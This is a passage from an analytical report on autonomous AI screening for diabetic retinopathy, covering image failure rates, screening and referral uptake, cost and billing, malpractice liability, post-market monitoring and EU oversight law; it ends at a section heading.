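The 2018 trial gives a breakdown of the 73 people whom the researchers couldn't analyse. It is an imperfect guide to the software's failures, since 40 of them lacked a reference grading instead. Turning the paper's table around gives the share of each group that dropped out of the analysis:

| Group | Not analysable |
|---|---|
| Cloudy lens, or lens that graders could not assess | 35 of 120 (29%) |
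| Clear or artificial lens | 38 of 772 (5%) |
| Aged 65 or over | 35 of 288 (12%) |
| Under 65 | 38 of 604 (6%) |
| Black | 34 of 265 (13%) |
| White | 34 of 557 (6%) |

Lens clouding makes the largest difference. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in mean age or in race between the people they could analyse and the people they couldn't. But a simple comparison of the shares of Black and white participants who could be analysed gives a p value of about 0.001, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Abràmoff and colleagues don't explain the gap. It could come from differences between clinics, from cataract, or from how the cameras handle different eyes. The trial found that race had no significant effect on accuracy, but that finding covers only people who got a result. Neither German study recorded ethnicity, so they can't be used to check for a similar gap.

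The evidence on age is more consistent. In Karlsburg, patients who got a result were 46 years old on average, compared with 61 for those whose photographs the software rejected and 64 for those without a full set. Human-graded programmes have the same difficulty with older patients. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012) found that people with ungradable images were 72 on average.

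People with retinopathy may also be more likely to get no result. In the American trial, mtmDR was slightly more common among the 33 failures than among everyone else (30% against 24%), but the group is too small for the difference to mean much. The German study is larger and gives better evidence. An eye examination found moderate or severe retinopathy in 313 patients. The published percentages work out to 165 of them flagged by IDx-DR, 18 cleared and 130 given no result. That means 42% of the patients with this level of disease got no result, compared with 31% of the other patients.

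In the German study, IDx-DR caught 90.2% of cases of more than mild retinopathy among patients with a result, slightly better than in the American trial. The figure fell to 52.7% when Poschkamp's team also counted as missed the 130 patients who had the disease but got no result. That is a harsh way to count, because a hospital that examined everyone without a result would find those cases too. It would miss only the 18 patients with false negatives and catch 94% of cases. But it would have to examine 900 of the 1,716 patients, 571 of them only because the software had given no result.

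### What the clinic can do next

The trial suggests that drops are well worth the wait for a patient who has no result and hasn't yet had them. If the photographs are still unusable, another attempt next year may not help. Of the 3,567 people in Scotland whose images were ungradable at their first screening, 28.4% had ungradable images again at the next one, 61.6% had no retinopathy and 10.0% had some.

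The German results suggest that having a person read the rejected photographs would do little. An ophthalmologist could read the photographs of 1,217 patients, only 72 more than IDx-DR could. Most of the photographs that the software couldn't read were also too poor for a specialist, so these patients needed better pictures or a direct examination. Scotland's programme uses a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light, to examine people whom its cameras can't photograph well.

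Another option is to use the poor photographs anyway. Poschkamp and colleagues also tested RetCAD, which scores every image for severity, even those it marks as poor. At its maker's threshold, it missed far more disease than IDx-DR among the patients each could assess. With a lower referral threshold, it detected 93.6% of cases among patients with photographs. Including patients without any photographs, the hospital would have had to examine 766 people instead of 900, and either program would have missed two people with severe retinopathy. This is promising, but the team chose the lower threshold using the same patients, so RetCAD would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere. Its maker also supplied the analyses free of charge.

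Referral remains the safest choice when a retest fails, and it is often useful even if the patient has no retinopathy. The American study of human readers cites earlier work in which about half of patients with ungradable images had significant eye disease of some kind. These referrals also add to specialists' workload. In the Canadian clinic, 13 of the 55 referrals were for patients without a result.

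When the system gives no result, staff decide whether to try again, whether dilating drops are safe and where to send the patient, and a specialist then makes the diagnosis from the beginning. IDx-DR was autonomous for 96% of the people counted in its trial but for only about two-thirds of the patients in Karlsburg. The software does not show why the photographs were unusable, so staff have to ask about symptoms and earlier eye problems to judge how urgent the appointment is.

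## Do more patients get screened and reach treatment?

Accurate screening protects a patient's sight only if she has the examination, attends the specialist appointment and keeps up with any treatment. More patients complete an eye examination when a clinic offers autonomous screening during a routine visit. There is weaker evidence that they are more likely to see a specialist after a positive result, and none of the trials measured whether fewer people lose their sight.

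Much of the research comes from a small group. Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes IDx-DR, is an author of six of the studies discussed here, and two academics, Risa Wolf and Roomasa Channa, worked with him on four of those. This matters less for a randomised trial that counts appointments than for a model whose results depend on the inputs its authors choose.

### Completing the examination

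*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports ACCESS, a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 at an academic diabetes centre. The researchers gave 81 participants an IDx-DR examination on the spot. The other 83 got a referral to an eye care provider and scripted education about why the examination matters. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 18 (22%) of the 82 people analysed in the referral group.

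The 100% was close to inevitable, because nobody in the AI group had to make another trip and only six of the 170 eligible people had declined to join the trial. The 22% is harder to interpret, because the education probably raised it but the entry rules may have lowered it. The trial admitted anyone who had gone six months without an eye examination, although the usual interval is a year. A participant last examined seven months before enrolment wouldn't have been due for another examination until five months into the six-month follow-up. The FDA hasn't cleared IDx-DR for people this young.

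The gain is much smaller among adults in ordinary clinics. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 17,000 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins Medicine, where some primary care clinics introduced LumineticsCore between 2019 and 2021. At those clinics, the share of patients who had a yearly examination, either with the software or from an ophthalmologist, rose from 46.1% to 54.5%. At the other clinics it stayed at about 40%. After adjustment for patient differences, the rise was 7.6 percentage points greater at the clinics with the software, or roughly 420 more people examined among the 5,580 patients those clinics had in 2021.

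The health system didn't choose the clinics at random. A clinic willing to adopt a new camera may also have been sending more reminders. We have only one year of data from before the change, so we can't tell whether these clinics were already improving. The pandemic also fell between the two years. Still, the other clinics went through the same pandemic without improving, so the software probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

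Some of the patients least likely to be up to date on screening gained the most. The rate rose from 45.5% to 57.4% among Black patients and from 30.2% to 43.8% among people with Medicaid. It rose by only about three percentage points among patients who preferred a language other than English, but there were just 130 of them in 2021, too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Even with the software, 45% of patients at these clinics went the year without an examination. A camera can't help a patient who has no appointment that year or whom the staff forget to screen. The 100% in ACCESS covers only patients who were already in the room and had agreed to the test.

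### From a positive result to a specialist

In ACCESS, 25 of the 81 people in the AI group had a positive result, and 16 of those 25 (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf's team call this significantly higher than the 22% in the referral group. But the 64% covers only people who had tested positive for eye disease, while the 22% covers people given routine advice to have their eyes checked. None of the 18 people in the referral group who attended turned out to have the disease.

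Many of the positive results were also wrong. Measured against a retina specialist's review of the photographs, the screening had 100% sensitivity and 78.9% specificity, which implies that about 10 of the 25 patients who tested positive had the disease. So at least six of the 16 who attended didn't have it.

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) is the largest review of this question and includes ACCESS among its six studies. Overall, referred patients in the AI pathways were 1.89 times as likely to attend their appointment (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), a difference of about 24 percentage points. That is about one more patient attending for every four referred. Leigh's team incorrectly write "for every four screened", though only a minority of screened patients are referred.

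The table lists the six studies with the comparison each one made.

| Study | What the comparison group received | Attended, AI pathway | Attended, comparison | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, United States (randomised) | Routine referral for everyone | 64% | 22% | 6 months |
| EyeArt in US primary care | Routine referral for everyone, in an earlier period | 55.4% | 18.7% | 12 months |
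| IDx-DR in a US university programme | Remote grading by people, in an earlier period | 35.5% | 12.0% | 90 days |
| Rwanda (randomised) | The same AI screening, with the result days later | 51.5% | 39.6% | 12 months |
| China | Grading by people, in an earlier period | 77.8% | 58.4% | 2 weeks |
| Thailand | Grading by people, in alternate weeks | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% | Not stated |

All six studies found gains, but the average of 1.89 isn't much use to a clinic. Leigh and colleagues estimate that about 92% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, and rate the certainty of the evidence as low. The largest gains come from the two studies that compared people with a positive result to people with a routine referral. Several programmes also did more than run the software: the EyeArt clinic phoned patients to book the appointment,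 the Thai system sent text reminders, and the Chinese one gave patients computer-generated advice on managing their diabetes. The Thai comparison figure is 70.9% in the review's table but 77.3% in its text, where the difference between the Thai groups is reported as not statistically significant.

Not all of these systems were autonomous. An earlier review, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati et al., 2025), lists the AI in the US university programme as an aid to human graders.

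The Rwandan trial is the most informative of the six because its two groups differed only in how and when patients got their results. The same software decided who needed a referral in both groups. One group got a colour-coded report immediately, while the other was told by text message and phone three to five days later, after a person had graded the photographs. Attendance was 12 percentage points higher in the group that got immediate results. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), so the true effect could be very small or about twice as large.

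The most reasonable estimate is that speed alone achieves a gain of around 12 points. This benefit doesn't depend on software, since a human grader at the clinic or on a live video link could also give patients their results before they leave. Few services work that way because they would need a grader available whenever a patient arrived.

### The Johns Hopkins study of 3,745 adults

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes a more recent study of 3,745 American adults with diabetes who came to the Wilmer Eye Institute for a retinopathy evaluation between August 2020 and September 2022. Primary care clinicians had referred 3,352 of them, and AI screening had led to the other 393 referrals. Of the AI group, 64.9% were African American, compared with 44.4% of the clinician group. *The Ophthalmologist* reported the finding as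 evidence that patients screened by AI were more likely to see a specialist, but the study's design can't support a claim that strong, because everyone in it had come for an evaluation.

According to the hospital, everyone in the study had already come to the eye institute. A completion rate can't be calculated from these figures because its denominator must include everyone referred, even those who never came.

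The percentages describe the racial make-up of the people who attended. Suppose a clinic with the software refers 65 Black patients and 35 others, and half of each group attend. About 65% of the people who reach the eye institute will be Black, and the share would be the same if a tenth of each group attended, or all of them. In Huang's data from the same health system, 47.5% of patients at the clinics with the software in 2021 were Black, compared with 32.5% at the others.

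The researchers used statistical matching to make the two groups more alike, and still found that the patients who attended after AI screening were 15% more likely to be African American. Matching can balance the characteristics in patients' records, but it can't account for the people who never attended. The two groups also had different reasons to come, since the AI patients had been told that the software had found disease or couldn't read their photographs. Patients with a positive result could choose a specialist elsewhere, and anyone who did would be missing from the data.

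T. Y. Alvin Liu, who led the study, says that patients are more convinced they need care if they get immediate results with clear instructions. The Rwandan trial gives this some support, but the Johns Hopkins figures don't test it.

A trial in two community clinics for people on low incomes in San Diego County could show whether AI screening helps more patients get screened and reach treatment. According to Digital Watch's *Autonomous AI may improve diabetic eye screening in safety-net clinics*, researchers are randomly assigning patients who haven't had a retinopathy screening for 11 months to on-the-spot AI screening or the usual referral. They will track whether patients complete their referrals. The organisers have published the trial's design, but the article reports no results.

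### What happens to the specialists' time

If the software clears most patients in primary care, specialists should have more time for people who need them. Abràmoff led a trial of this idea at an eye hospital in Bangladesh (Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*).

The researchers randomised whole clinic days rather than individual patients. Across all 105 days, 993 eligible patients with diabetes had an AI examination. On 51 days, patients with a negative result went home without seeing any of the clinic's three specialists. On the other 54, everyone saw a specialist whatever the AI result. The specialists didn't know which kind of day it was.

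The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour on the AI days and 1.14 on the others, an increase of 40%. Specialists worked at the same pace on both, seeing 858 patients with diabetes in 763 hours on the AI days and 920 in 819 hours on the other days, or 1.12 an hour. The increase came from another 331 visits that the software completed by itself.

Other patients with diabetes, who weren't eligible for AI screening, filled the places that opened up. The trial shows that more people find out whether they have diabetic eye disease, but it doesn't show that more get treated. The clinic scheduled 0.61 treatments for the disease per day on AI days and 0.70 on the other days. That difference is well within chance, and the numbers are too small to rule out a modest increase with AI.

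The result also depends on there always being patients waiting. American specialists usually see patients by appointment, so the time the software frees helps other patients only if someone books them into it.

### Predicting the effect on vision

Without data on vision, Channa, Wolf and colleagues (2023) used a model in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*. It predicts that 1,535 of every 100,000 adults with diabetes would lose vision within five years with AI screening, compared with 1,625 if clinics referred everyone to an eye care provider and 1,637 with no screening. The difference between AI screening and referral is 90 per 100,000, or about one person in 1,100. Among 30 million Americans with diabetes, that would be 27,000 people.

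The model is a *Markov model*, in which an imaginary population moves between states of health with fixed probabilities. A person can have no disease, disease that mainly calls for better control of blood sugar, disease that needs laser treatment or injections, or vision loss. People who need laser treatment or injections are assigned a 7.5% chance of moving to vision loss if untreated and a 2% chance if treated. Screening reduces vision loss in the model by getting more of them treated.

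Three inputs account for most of the difference between the two kinds of screening. Multiplying them gives the share of people with disease who reach eye care after one round.

| Model input | AI screening | Eye care provider |
|---|---|---|
| Patient accepts screening | 95% | 20% |
| Screening detects the disease | 87% | 33% |
| Patient attends follow-up care after a positive result | 75% | 29% |
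| All three | 62% | 2% |

These inputs made it almost certain that AI screening would come out ahead. Channa's team say they biased the model against the software wherever they had to choose a value, but this is hard to reconcile with the table. The 95% acceptance rate comes from a study of young people at a diabetes clinic, while the model is about adults. The 20% is far below the half to two-thirds of Americans with diabetes who have a yearly examination, according to Medicare claims and the national survey. The 33% is the lowest of the three figures for ophthalmologists cited in the 2018 trial paper, the highest of which is 73%.

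Other defensible inputs give a much smaller gap than 62% to 2%. Suppose 55% of patients have an AI examination, which is generous to the software because the 54.5% at Johns Hopkins also counts patients whom an ophthalmologist examined. Suppose also that, without the software, 50% would see an eye care provider who detects 73% of the disease. If three-quarters of the patients with a positive result then get follow-up care in both cases, 36% of people with disease would reach it through AI screening and 27% through the provider.

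AI screening came out ahead in almost every test of the model's assumptions. But these tests varied one or two inputs at a time, and the case for the eye care provider looks much better only when all three change together. The model also leaves out the benefit of the provider finding glaucoma or other diseases, and it doesn't include remote grading by people, the software's closest competitor.

The model assumes that only about a quarter of patients keep up with the care their doctors recommend. If all patients did, AI screening would prevent another 367 cases of vision loss per 100,000, nearly four times as many as introducing the software prevents. Better drugs and procedures would prevent only 25 to 28 more.

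Nobody appears to have tested these predictions against patients' actual eyesight. Channa's team built the model because no such data existed, and in June 2026 Liu still described vision outcomes as future work. The small difference the model predicts, 1,625 versus 1,535 per 100,000, helps explain the delay. By a standard calculation, a trial would need to follow about 300,000 people in each group for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing health records from large insurers or national programmes is more realistic, but as in the Johns Hopkins studies, it would be hard to separate the software's effect from other differences between clinics.

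### Where people with the disease drop out

The table combines the separate findings in sequence for 1,000 adults who are eligible for screening at a clinic that has the software. It assumes that 200 of them have mtmDR, close to the share among the ordinary recruits in the 2018 trial. It follows those 200 twice, first with observed rates and then with the rates that Channa's model assumes for AI screening. It treats every examination as if the software had done it, although the Johns Hopkins rate includes some people who went to an ophthalmologist.

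| Step | Observed rate | People left | Model's rate | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has mtmDR | 20% of 1,000 (assumed) | 200 | 20% of 1,000 (assumed) | 200 |
| Has an examination this year | 54.5% (Johns Hopkins clinics with the software, 2021) | 109 | 95% | 190 |
| Gets a disease result | 96% (2018 trial, with drops) | 105 | Not in the model | 190 |
| Software detects the disease | 87% (2018 trial) | 91 | 87% | 165 |
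| Sees a specialist | 55.4% (EyeArt in US primary care, within a year) | 50 | 75% | 124 |
| Keeps up with treatment | 25% (assumed, from the model) | 13 | 25% | 31 |

At the observed rates, the clinic loses 91 of the 200 people before anyone takes a photograph, more than at any other step. Another 41 don't go on to see a specialist, and failed photographs and missed diagnoses together account for 18. At the model's rates, nearly everyone has the examination, and the biggest loss, 93 people, comes at the last step.

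The rates multiply, so improving the lowest one helps most. Software that read every set of photographs and never missed a case would raise the final number from 13 to only 15. Either examining every patient or getting every patient with a positive result to a specialist would raise it to 23. If everyone who saw a specialist kept up with treatment, it would be 50.

The evidence is weakest for the last step. For most people with mtmDR, treatment means controlling blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol. The model's figure for this step is based on how many patients reach recommended targets, although those who get only partway may still benefit. Only about 9 of the 1,000 people in the model have disease that already needs laser treatment or injections, so the 13 at the bottom of the table should not be read as the number of people saved from blindness.

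The chain is also too pessimistic for patients who stay with the clinic for years, because someone who misses this year's examination may have the next one. People who agree to screening are also probably more likely than average to attend an appointment. Still, the chain gives a fair idea of the proportions. Within a single year, a clinic that already has the software would gain far more from a better reminder system than from more accurate software.

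### How many clinics use it

Most American patients never get autonomous screening because few clinics have the software. Since January 2021, US clinics have had a billing code for it, 92229. The insurer Anthem gives the code's wording as "point-of-care autonomous analysis and report". Two older codes cover photographs that people read remotely, 92227 when clinical staff read them and 92228 when physicians do.

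A study in JAMA Ophthalmology examined how often clinics used these codes. According to Medical Dialogues, it covered 62 healthcare organisations and nearly five million patients with diabetes from 2019 to 2023. Only 4.2% of those patients had any imaging for retinopathy. Modern Retina's *Study examines the use of AI based detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports that the AI code accounted for 3,440 of 154,136 imaging cases (2.2%). That works out to about 0.09% of all the patients with diabetes. Medical Dialogues gives the 0.09% as a share of screenings, which can't be right.

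Use of AI imaging was also flat. Clinics billed its code for 58.0 of every 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, while traditional remote imaging grew by 185%. More than 80% of patients who had AI imaging lived in the South, compared with 40% of those who had other kinds of imaging, so a few health systems may account for most AI imaging.

The figure of 3,440 comes from 62 organisations, not the whole country, and it misses any AI screening that a clinic didn't bill or billed under another code. It is also almost three years old. OHDSI, a network of health databases, may produce a newer count, as it has a protocol for a study of adults with type 2 diabetes up to the end of 2024. Unless use has risen enormously since 2023, autonomous screening remains rare in the country that first authorised it.

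### What clinics are paid and what they spend

The billing code for autonomous AI analysis pays more than the codes for human readings. Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* gives national rates for 2023 of $40.28 for autonomous analysis, $29.14 for a physician's reading and $17.35 for a reading by staff. US payers set these rates by assigning each procedure relative value units, which are meant to reflect its work and expense, and converting the units into dollars. The physician's code covers both professional judgement and the technical cost of the imaging, while the staff code covers only the technical cost.

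Before the AI code existed, the two older codes paid so little that many practices billed for an ordinary retinal photograph instead, although that code wasn't designed for remote screening. In 2019 the older codes paid about $16 and $37, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for teleophthalmology for remote diabetic eye screening*, while the photograph code paid about $52.

A clinic paid $40.28 per examination would need 370 to 550 examinations to recover the camera's price of $15,000 to $22,000. A practice that screens 100 patients a year would need roughly four to five and a half years, and would also have to pay its staff and the software company. Researchers quoted by Eyes On Eyecare attribute primary care's slow adoption of the system to the combination of modest payment, camera costs and the expense of connecting it to patient records.

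The connection to patient records is the easiest of these to fix. Retinal Physician's *DR screening integrated into Epic EMR* reports AEYE Health's announcement that clinics can order its test and see the result inside Epic, a widely used records system. The company also claims that screening at UMass Memorial Health rose from 29% to 49% of patients in four months after staff began using the software this way. It gives no figures for comparable clinics, so other causes may explain some of the rise.

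A clinic can lose money on screening while the health system saves. AJMC (2026) describes a cost analysis of the Canadian clinic in Thunder Bay that screened 202 patients with EyeArt. The analysis compares the clinic's results with a hypothetical in which family doctors refer every patient to an ophthalmologist. The clinic referred 55 people, so the software replaced 147 specialist visits if all 202 would have gone to the ophthalmologist. If only half would have gone, it replaced 46 at most. The estimated saving therefore depends heavily on assumed attendance, and spending less because patients miss visits does not benefit them.

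American estimates have the same weakness. In *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams*, Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann (2026) use another Markov model to compare AI screening, remote grading and eye care professionals. They say the economic value of AI screening and remote grading in US health systems is not yet well defined. Leigh and colleagues recommend that such models use separate attendance rates for patients screened with and without AI. Few American clinics have published those rates for adults, but the San Diego trial should supply some.

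## Who is responsible when no physician reviews the images?

No clinician looks at the photographs before IDx-DR gives its result, so when it clears a patient who has retinopathy, there is no clinician who misread them. The maker says it accepts liability for the software's performance, and the American Medical Association says developers of autonomous AI should accept such liability. Neither statement is law, and the clinic is still responsible for most of the steps around the result.

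### How liability depends on who decides

To win a malpractice claim, a patient must show that a physician breached a duty of care, usually by departing from accepted practice, and that the breach harmed her. Assistive software changes this very little. If the software misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with the result, the radiologist made the decision and is responsible for it. Vendors often write this into their contracts. Lunit (2026), which sells software for reading medical scans, has customers agree not to use its products to replace or overrule a licensed provider's judgement.

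A primary care physician who orders an IDx-DR test hasn't seen the photographs and probably couldn't grade them. Robeznieks, in *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, reports Abràmoff's argument that the physician has outsourced the decision to the AI, so its creator should be liable for how it performs. The argument is good because the company designed the software and set its threshold, while the physician has no way to catch its errors. It also helps sell the product. Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021), in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, write that clarity about liability makes physicians more willing to accept the software.

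The AMA adopted much the same position in 2019 and reaffirmed it in 2022 and 2025. Its policy, reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), places liability on whoever is best able to know the risks and prevent the harm. For autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat, that is the developer, who "must accept this liability" for system failure or misdiagnosis, including by carrying insurance and through its agreements with users. The policy commits the AMA, a professional association, to lobby for this rule. It does not bind developers or courts, although Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava say the AMA "required" developers to accept liability.

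Other AMA policies are harder to reconcile with autonomous screening. Under one, a qualified human should, with few exceptions, be able to intervene in medical decisions or override the AI, and that person must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Most primary care physicians can't grade retinal photographs, so a clinic that uses IDx-DR would have to count as an exception, and the policy doesn't list its exceptions. In June 2026 the AMA went further and adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the new policy also calls for such tools to work within a physician-led team, at the treating physician's direction. IDx-DR can loosely meet that condition, because a clinician orders the test and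 acts on the result.

### What the maker of IDx-DR has promised

Abràmoff told a Federal Trade Commission hearing in November 2018 that the company had medical liability insurance, according to Innovation Iowa's *Coralville startup becomes the first FDA-authorized artificial intelligence diagnostics system*. When the AMA announced its policy in 2019, he welcomed it and said the company had been "advocating for and practicing" this for years, DocWire News' *Medical Industry Takes an Important Step Towards Embracing AI* reported. The 2021 commentary, two of whose three authors held shares in Digital Diagnostics, states that the company assumes liability for the AI's performance.

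*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) describes the commitment to accept liability as contractual, and as exceptional because most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with physicians. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (Abràmoff, Tobey and Char) defines autonomous AI as systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. Accepting liability is a useful thing to demand of a company but an odd way to classify software, since a company could make the same program stop being autonomous by rewriting its contract.

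None of these statements gives the wording of the contract or the size of the insurance policy, and both matter. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) explains that AI companies may negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital, or require the hospital to cover the cost when its own staff caused the harm. A clinic would have to pay any damages above such a cap. The patient isn't a party to the contract and can still sue the clinic, which would then have to recover the money from the company.

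Clinics also help pay for this protection. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022) includes liability protection among the costs that an AI company recovers through its price. This works a little like insurance, with each examination contributing to the cost of the rare claim.

The promise doesn't appear to have been tested in court. Saenz's team, which includes Abràmoff, wrote in 2023 that real clarity would come only as judges decide cases. In March 2026, Hanhart and colleagues still considered responsibility for errors inadequately resolved. Neither paper cites a ruling on retinopathy that autonomous software missed.

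### A missed case on good photographs

Suppose the 58-year-old woman from the earlier example meets every condition on the label and has clear photographs. The software gives a negative result, and she loses sight to macular edema before her next screening. The developer is the most plausible party to hold responsible. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a systematic review, reports that Abràmoff and his co-authors think creators of autonomous AI should be liable if the clinic used the product properly and on label. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* describes liability shifting towards the manufacturer in a similar way, provided the clinician can prove they used the tool exactly as intended. The clinic would therefore want a record that its staff had asked about symptoms.

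The woman could still lose her case, because a wrong result doesn't by itself prove negligence. Saenz and colleagues suggest that a developer could well be negligent if it tested its software on the same data it used for training. They add that a developer could be in breach of contract if its software doesn't perform to the agreed specifications. But IDx-DR's label includes the trial results, in which the software missed about 13% of cases, so one missed case is consistent with the specification.

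She could also try product liability law, which holds manufacturers liable for defective products. According to *Behind the mask*, a review of AI in ophthalmology, US courts have been reluctant to apply it to developers of healthcare algorithms. The company's promise would help her most if it covered missed cases that involve no negligence, but its public statements don't make clear whether it does.

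The physician is probably safer from liability. Saenz and colleagues describe eight situations that legal scholars have set out, and the physician might be liable in only two: when she ignores a correct recommendation for standard care, and when she follows a wrong recommendation for nonstandard care. Simulated jurors often excused her in the second case. The scheme fits screening poorly because it works best when a physician can recognise that a recommendation is unusual. After a false negative, "Screen again in 12 months" looks like ordinary advice, and she can't see that the result is wrong.

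### Three failures in the clinic

Now suppose nobody asks the woman about her floaters, which put her outside the label. The clinic is plausibly responsible for this mistake. Testing someone outside the label isn't always negligent, since US physicians may use devices off label when they have a sound medical reason, and the ACCESS researchers tested people younger than the label allows. But this clinic has no such reason and tests her by oversight. The company might share the blame if it never trained staff to ask about symptoms.

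The clinic is also the likely defendant if the software returns *insufficient quality* and nobody repeats the test or refers the patient. The software has made no diagnosis that could be wrong, and the label's instructions are to retest or refer immediately. The clinic could hardly call the harm unforeseeable, because 10 of the 33 people without a result in the 2018 trial had mtmDR. The clinic's lawyer might instead look for a software fault, such as a display that made a missing result look like a negative one.

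The case against the clinic is clearest when the software detects disease and nobody makes the referral. The physician has then ignored a correct recommendation for standard care, one of the two situations in which legal scholars expect a physician to be liable. If the clinic booked the appointment but the patient didn't attend, liability would depend largely on how well staff had explained the result and whether they had tried to contact the patient again. The developer might be liable if a software fault had kept the result from reaching the physician.

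Hanhart and colleagues warn that clinicians can become "liability sinks", people who take the blame for AI decisions they barely control. This concern is serious when a vendor disclaims liability for a diagnosis the physician couldn't check, but less persuasive for these three failures, because the clinic controlled the step that went wrong. In a July 2026 interview with *The Insight Series*, published by the US medical device industry association AdvaMed, Jacque Engle of Digital Diagnostics describes much the same division, saying that clinicians still order the examination, explain the findings and make the referrals.

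The company's promise therefore covers a fairly small part of what goes wrong. In the previous section's estimate, the software missed 14 of the 200 people with mtmDR, and another 41 tested positive but never saw a specialist.

### What replaces a second look at each patient

Because no one is there to catch a mistake in an individual patient's result, the checks have to apply to the product as a whole. The FDA reviewed the trial before the product went on sale, and the company's protocol determines which software changes need a new application. Neither check catches problems that develop while the software stays the same, such as a scratched camera lens, the departure of a trained operator, or a change in the clinic's patients that makes them differ from those in the trial.

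Monitoring after sale can catch some of these problems. The FDA summary on Innolitics describes a system on the company's server that logs every transaction. The company could use such a log to compare clinics, and a sudden rise in insufficient-quality results at one clinic might point to a dirty lens or an untrained operator. But the log can't show which negative results are wrong. Reports from specialists don't solve this problem, because specialists mostly see patients who tested positive.

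To find missed cases, qualified graders have to review the photographs of some patients the software cleared. In the English triage model, they do this for a random 10% of those patients. A single American clinic would learn very little from an audit of that size. At 10% prevalence and the trial's accuracy, a clinic with results for 1,000 patients would clear about 829 of them, including 13 with mtmDR. A 10% sample would contain about one missed case on average and would have about a one in four chance of containing none.

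If the software's sensitivity at that clinic fell from 87% to 74%, the average number of missed cases in the audit would rise only to between two and three, which the clinic couldn't distinguish from chance. Across 100,000 patients, the same audit would include about 130 missed cases at the normal sensitivity and 260 at the lower one. The developer is therefore better placed than any clinic to run the audit, though an independent reading centre should do the grading. Even a large audit would miss macular edema that doesn't show in flat photographs.

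Little is publicly known about how companies monitor systems in use. Engle says that FDA clearance requires ongoing monitoring and oversight, but she gives no error rates or audit results. The special controls for this category don't require companies to publish their products' accuracy after sale. Manufacturers do have to report serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but missed retinopathy can easily go unnoticed, because by the time an eye doctor finds the disease, nobody may know whether it was already there at the last screening. Most of the public evidence comes from researchers at individual hospitals, such as those in Karlsburg.

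Saenz and colleagues describe hospital committees that test AI systems alongside normal care and watch for drops in performance. A small primary care practice, the intended setting for IDx-DR, is unlikely to have such a committee. Under AMA policy, developers should disclose how they monitor their products after sale, so a practice can at least request that information before it buys. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in April proposed regular meetings to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. A screening clinic would spend most of each meeting on healthy people. Reviewing a pooled random sample would find more errors for the same effort.

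### Human oversight under EU law

European law addresses human involvement more directly, but it doesn't require a physician to look at every photograph. The EU AI Act classes medical software as high risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which is true of most diagnostic software. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them in use can understand their limits, avoid relying on them automatically, and disregard or override their output. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is.

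A physician can meet part of this standard by referring a patient despite a negative result. But if she can't read the photographs, she has little basis for doing so unless the patient has symptoms. The Act doesn't specify whether that is enough for retinopathy screening.

Article 14 does not yet apply to these products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

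Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision can use health data only if the patient explicitly consents or a law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. A patient who consents can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision.

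A result that means a patient isn't screened again for a year could well count as a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR, especially if the result is wrong. Article 22 may still apply if a physician passes the result on. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws heavily on it. A physician who relays a result without seeing the photographs is in a similar position to that lender.

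Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava say that IDx-DR's European certificate covered autonomous use and that the product complies with Article 22, but they don't explain how it complies. The simplest way would be for the clinic to get explicit consent before the test and offer an eye specialist's examination to any patient who disputes the result.

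## Where do published autonomy scales place these systems?

IDx-DR is at the top of the published scales that rank software by whether a clinician checks the diagnosis. It ranks lower on scales that also include how many settings it can work in, and near the bottom of one that includes whether the software acts without waiting for a person. The rank matters because insurers, lawyers and EU regulators treat a system differently depending on how autonomous it is.

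Only some of the scales' authors classify IDx-DR themselves. For the others, we have to infer its place from their definitions.

### Who checks the diagnosis

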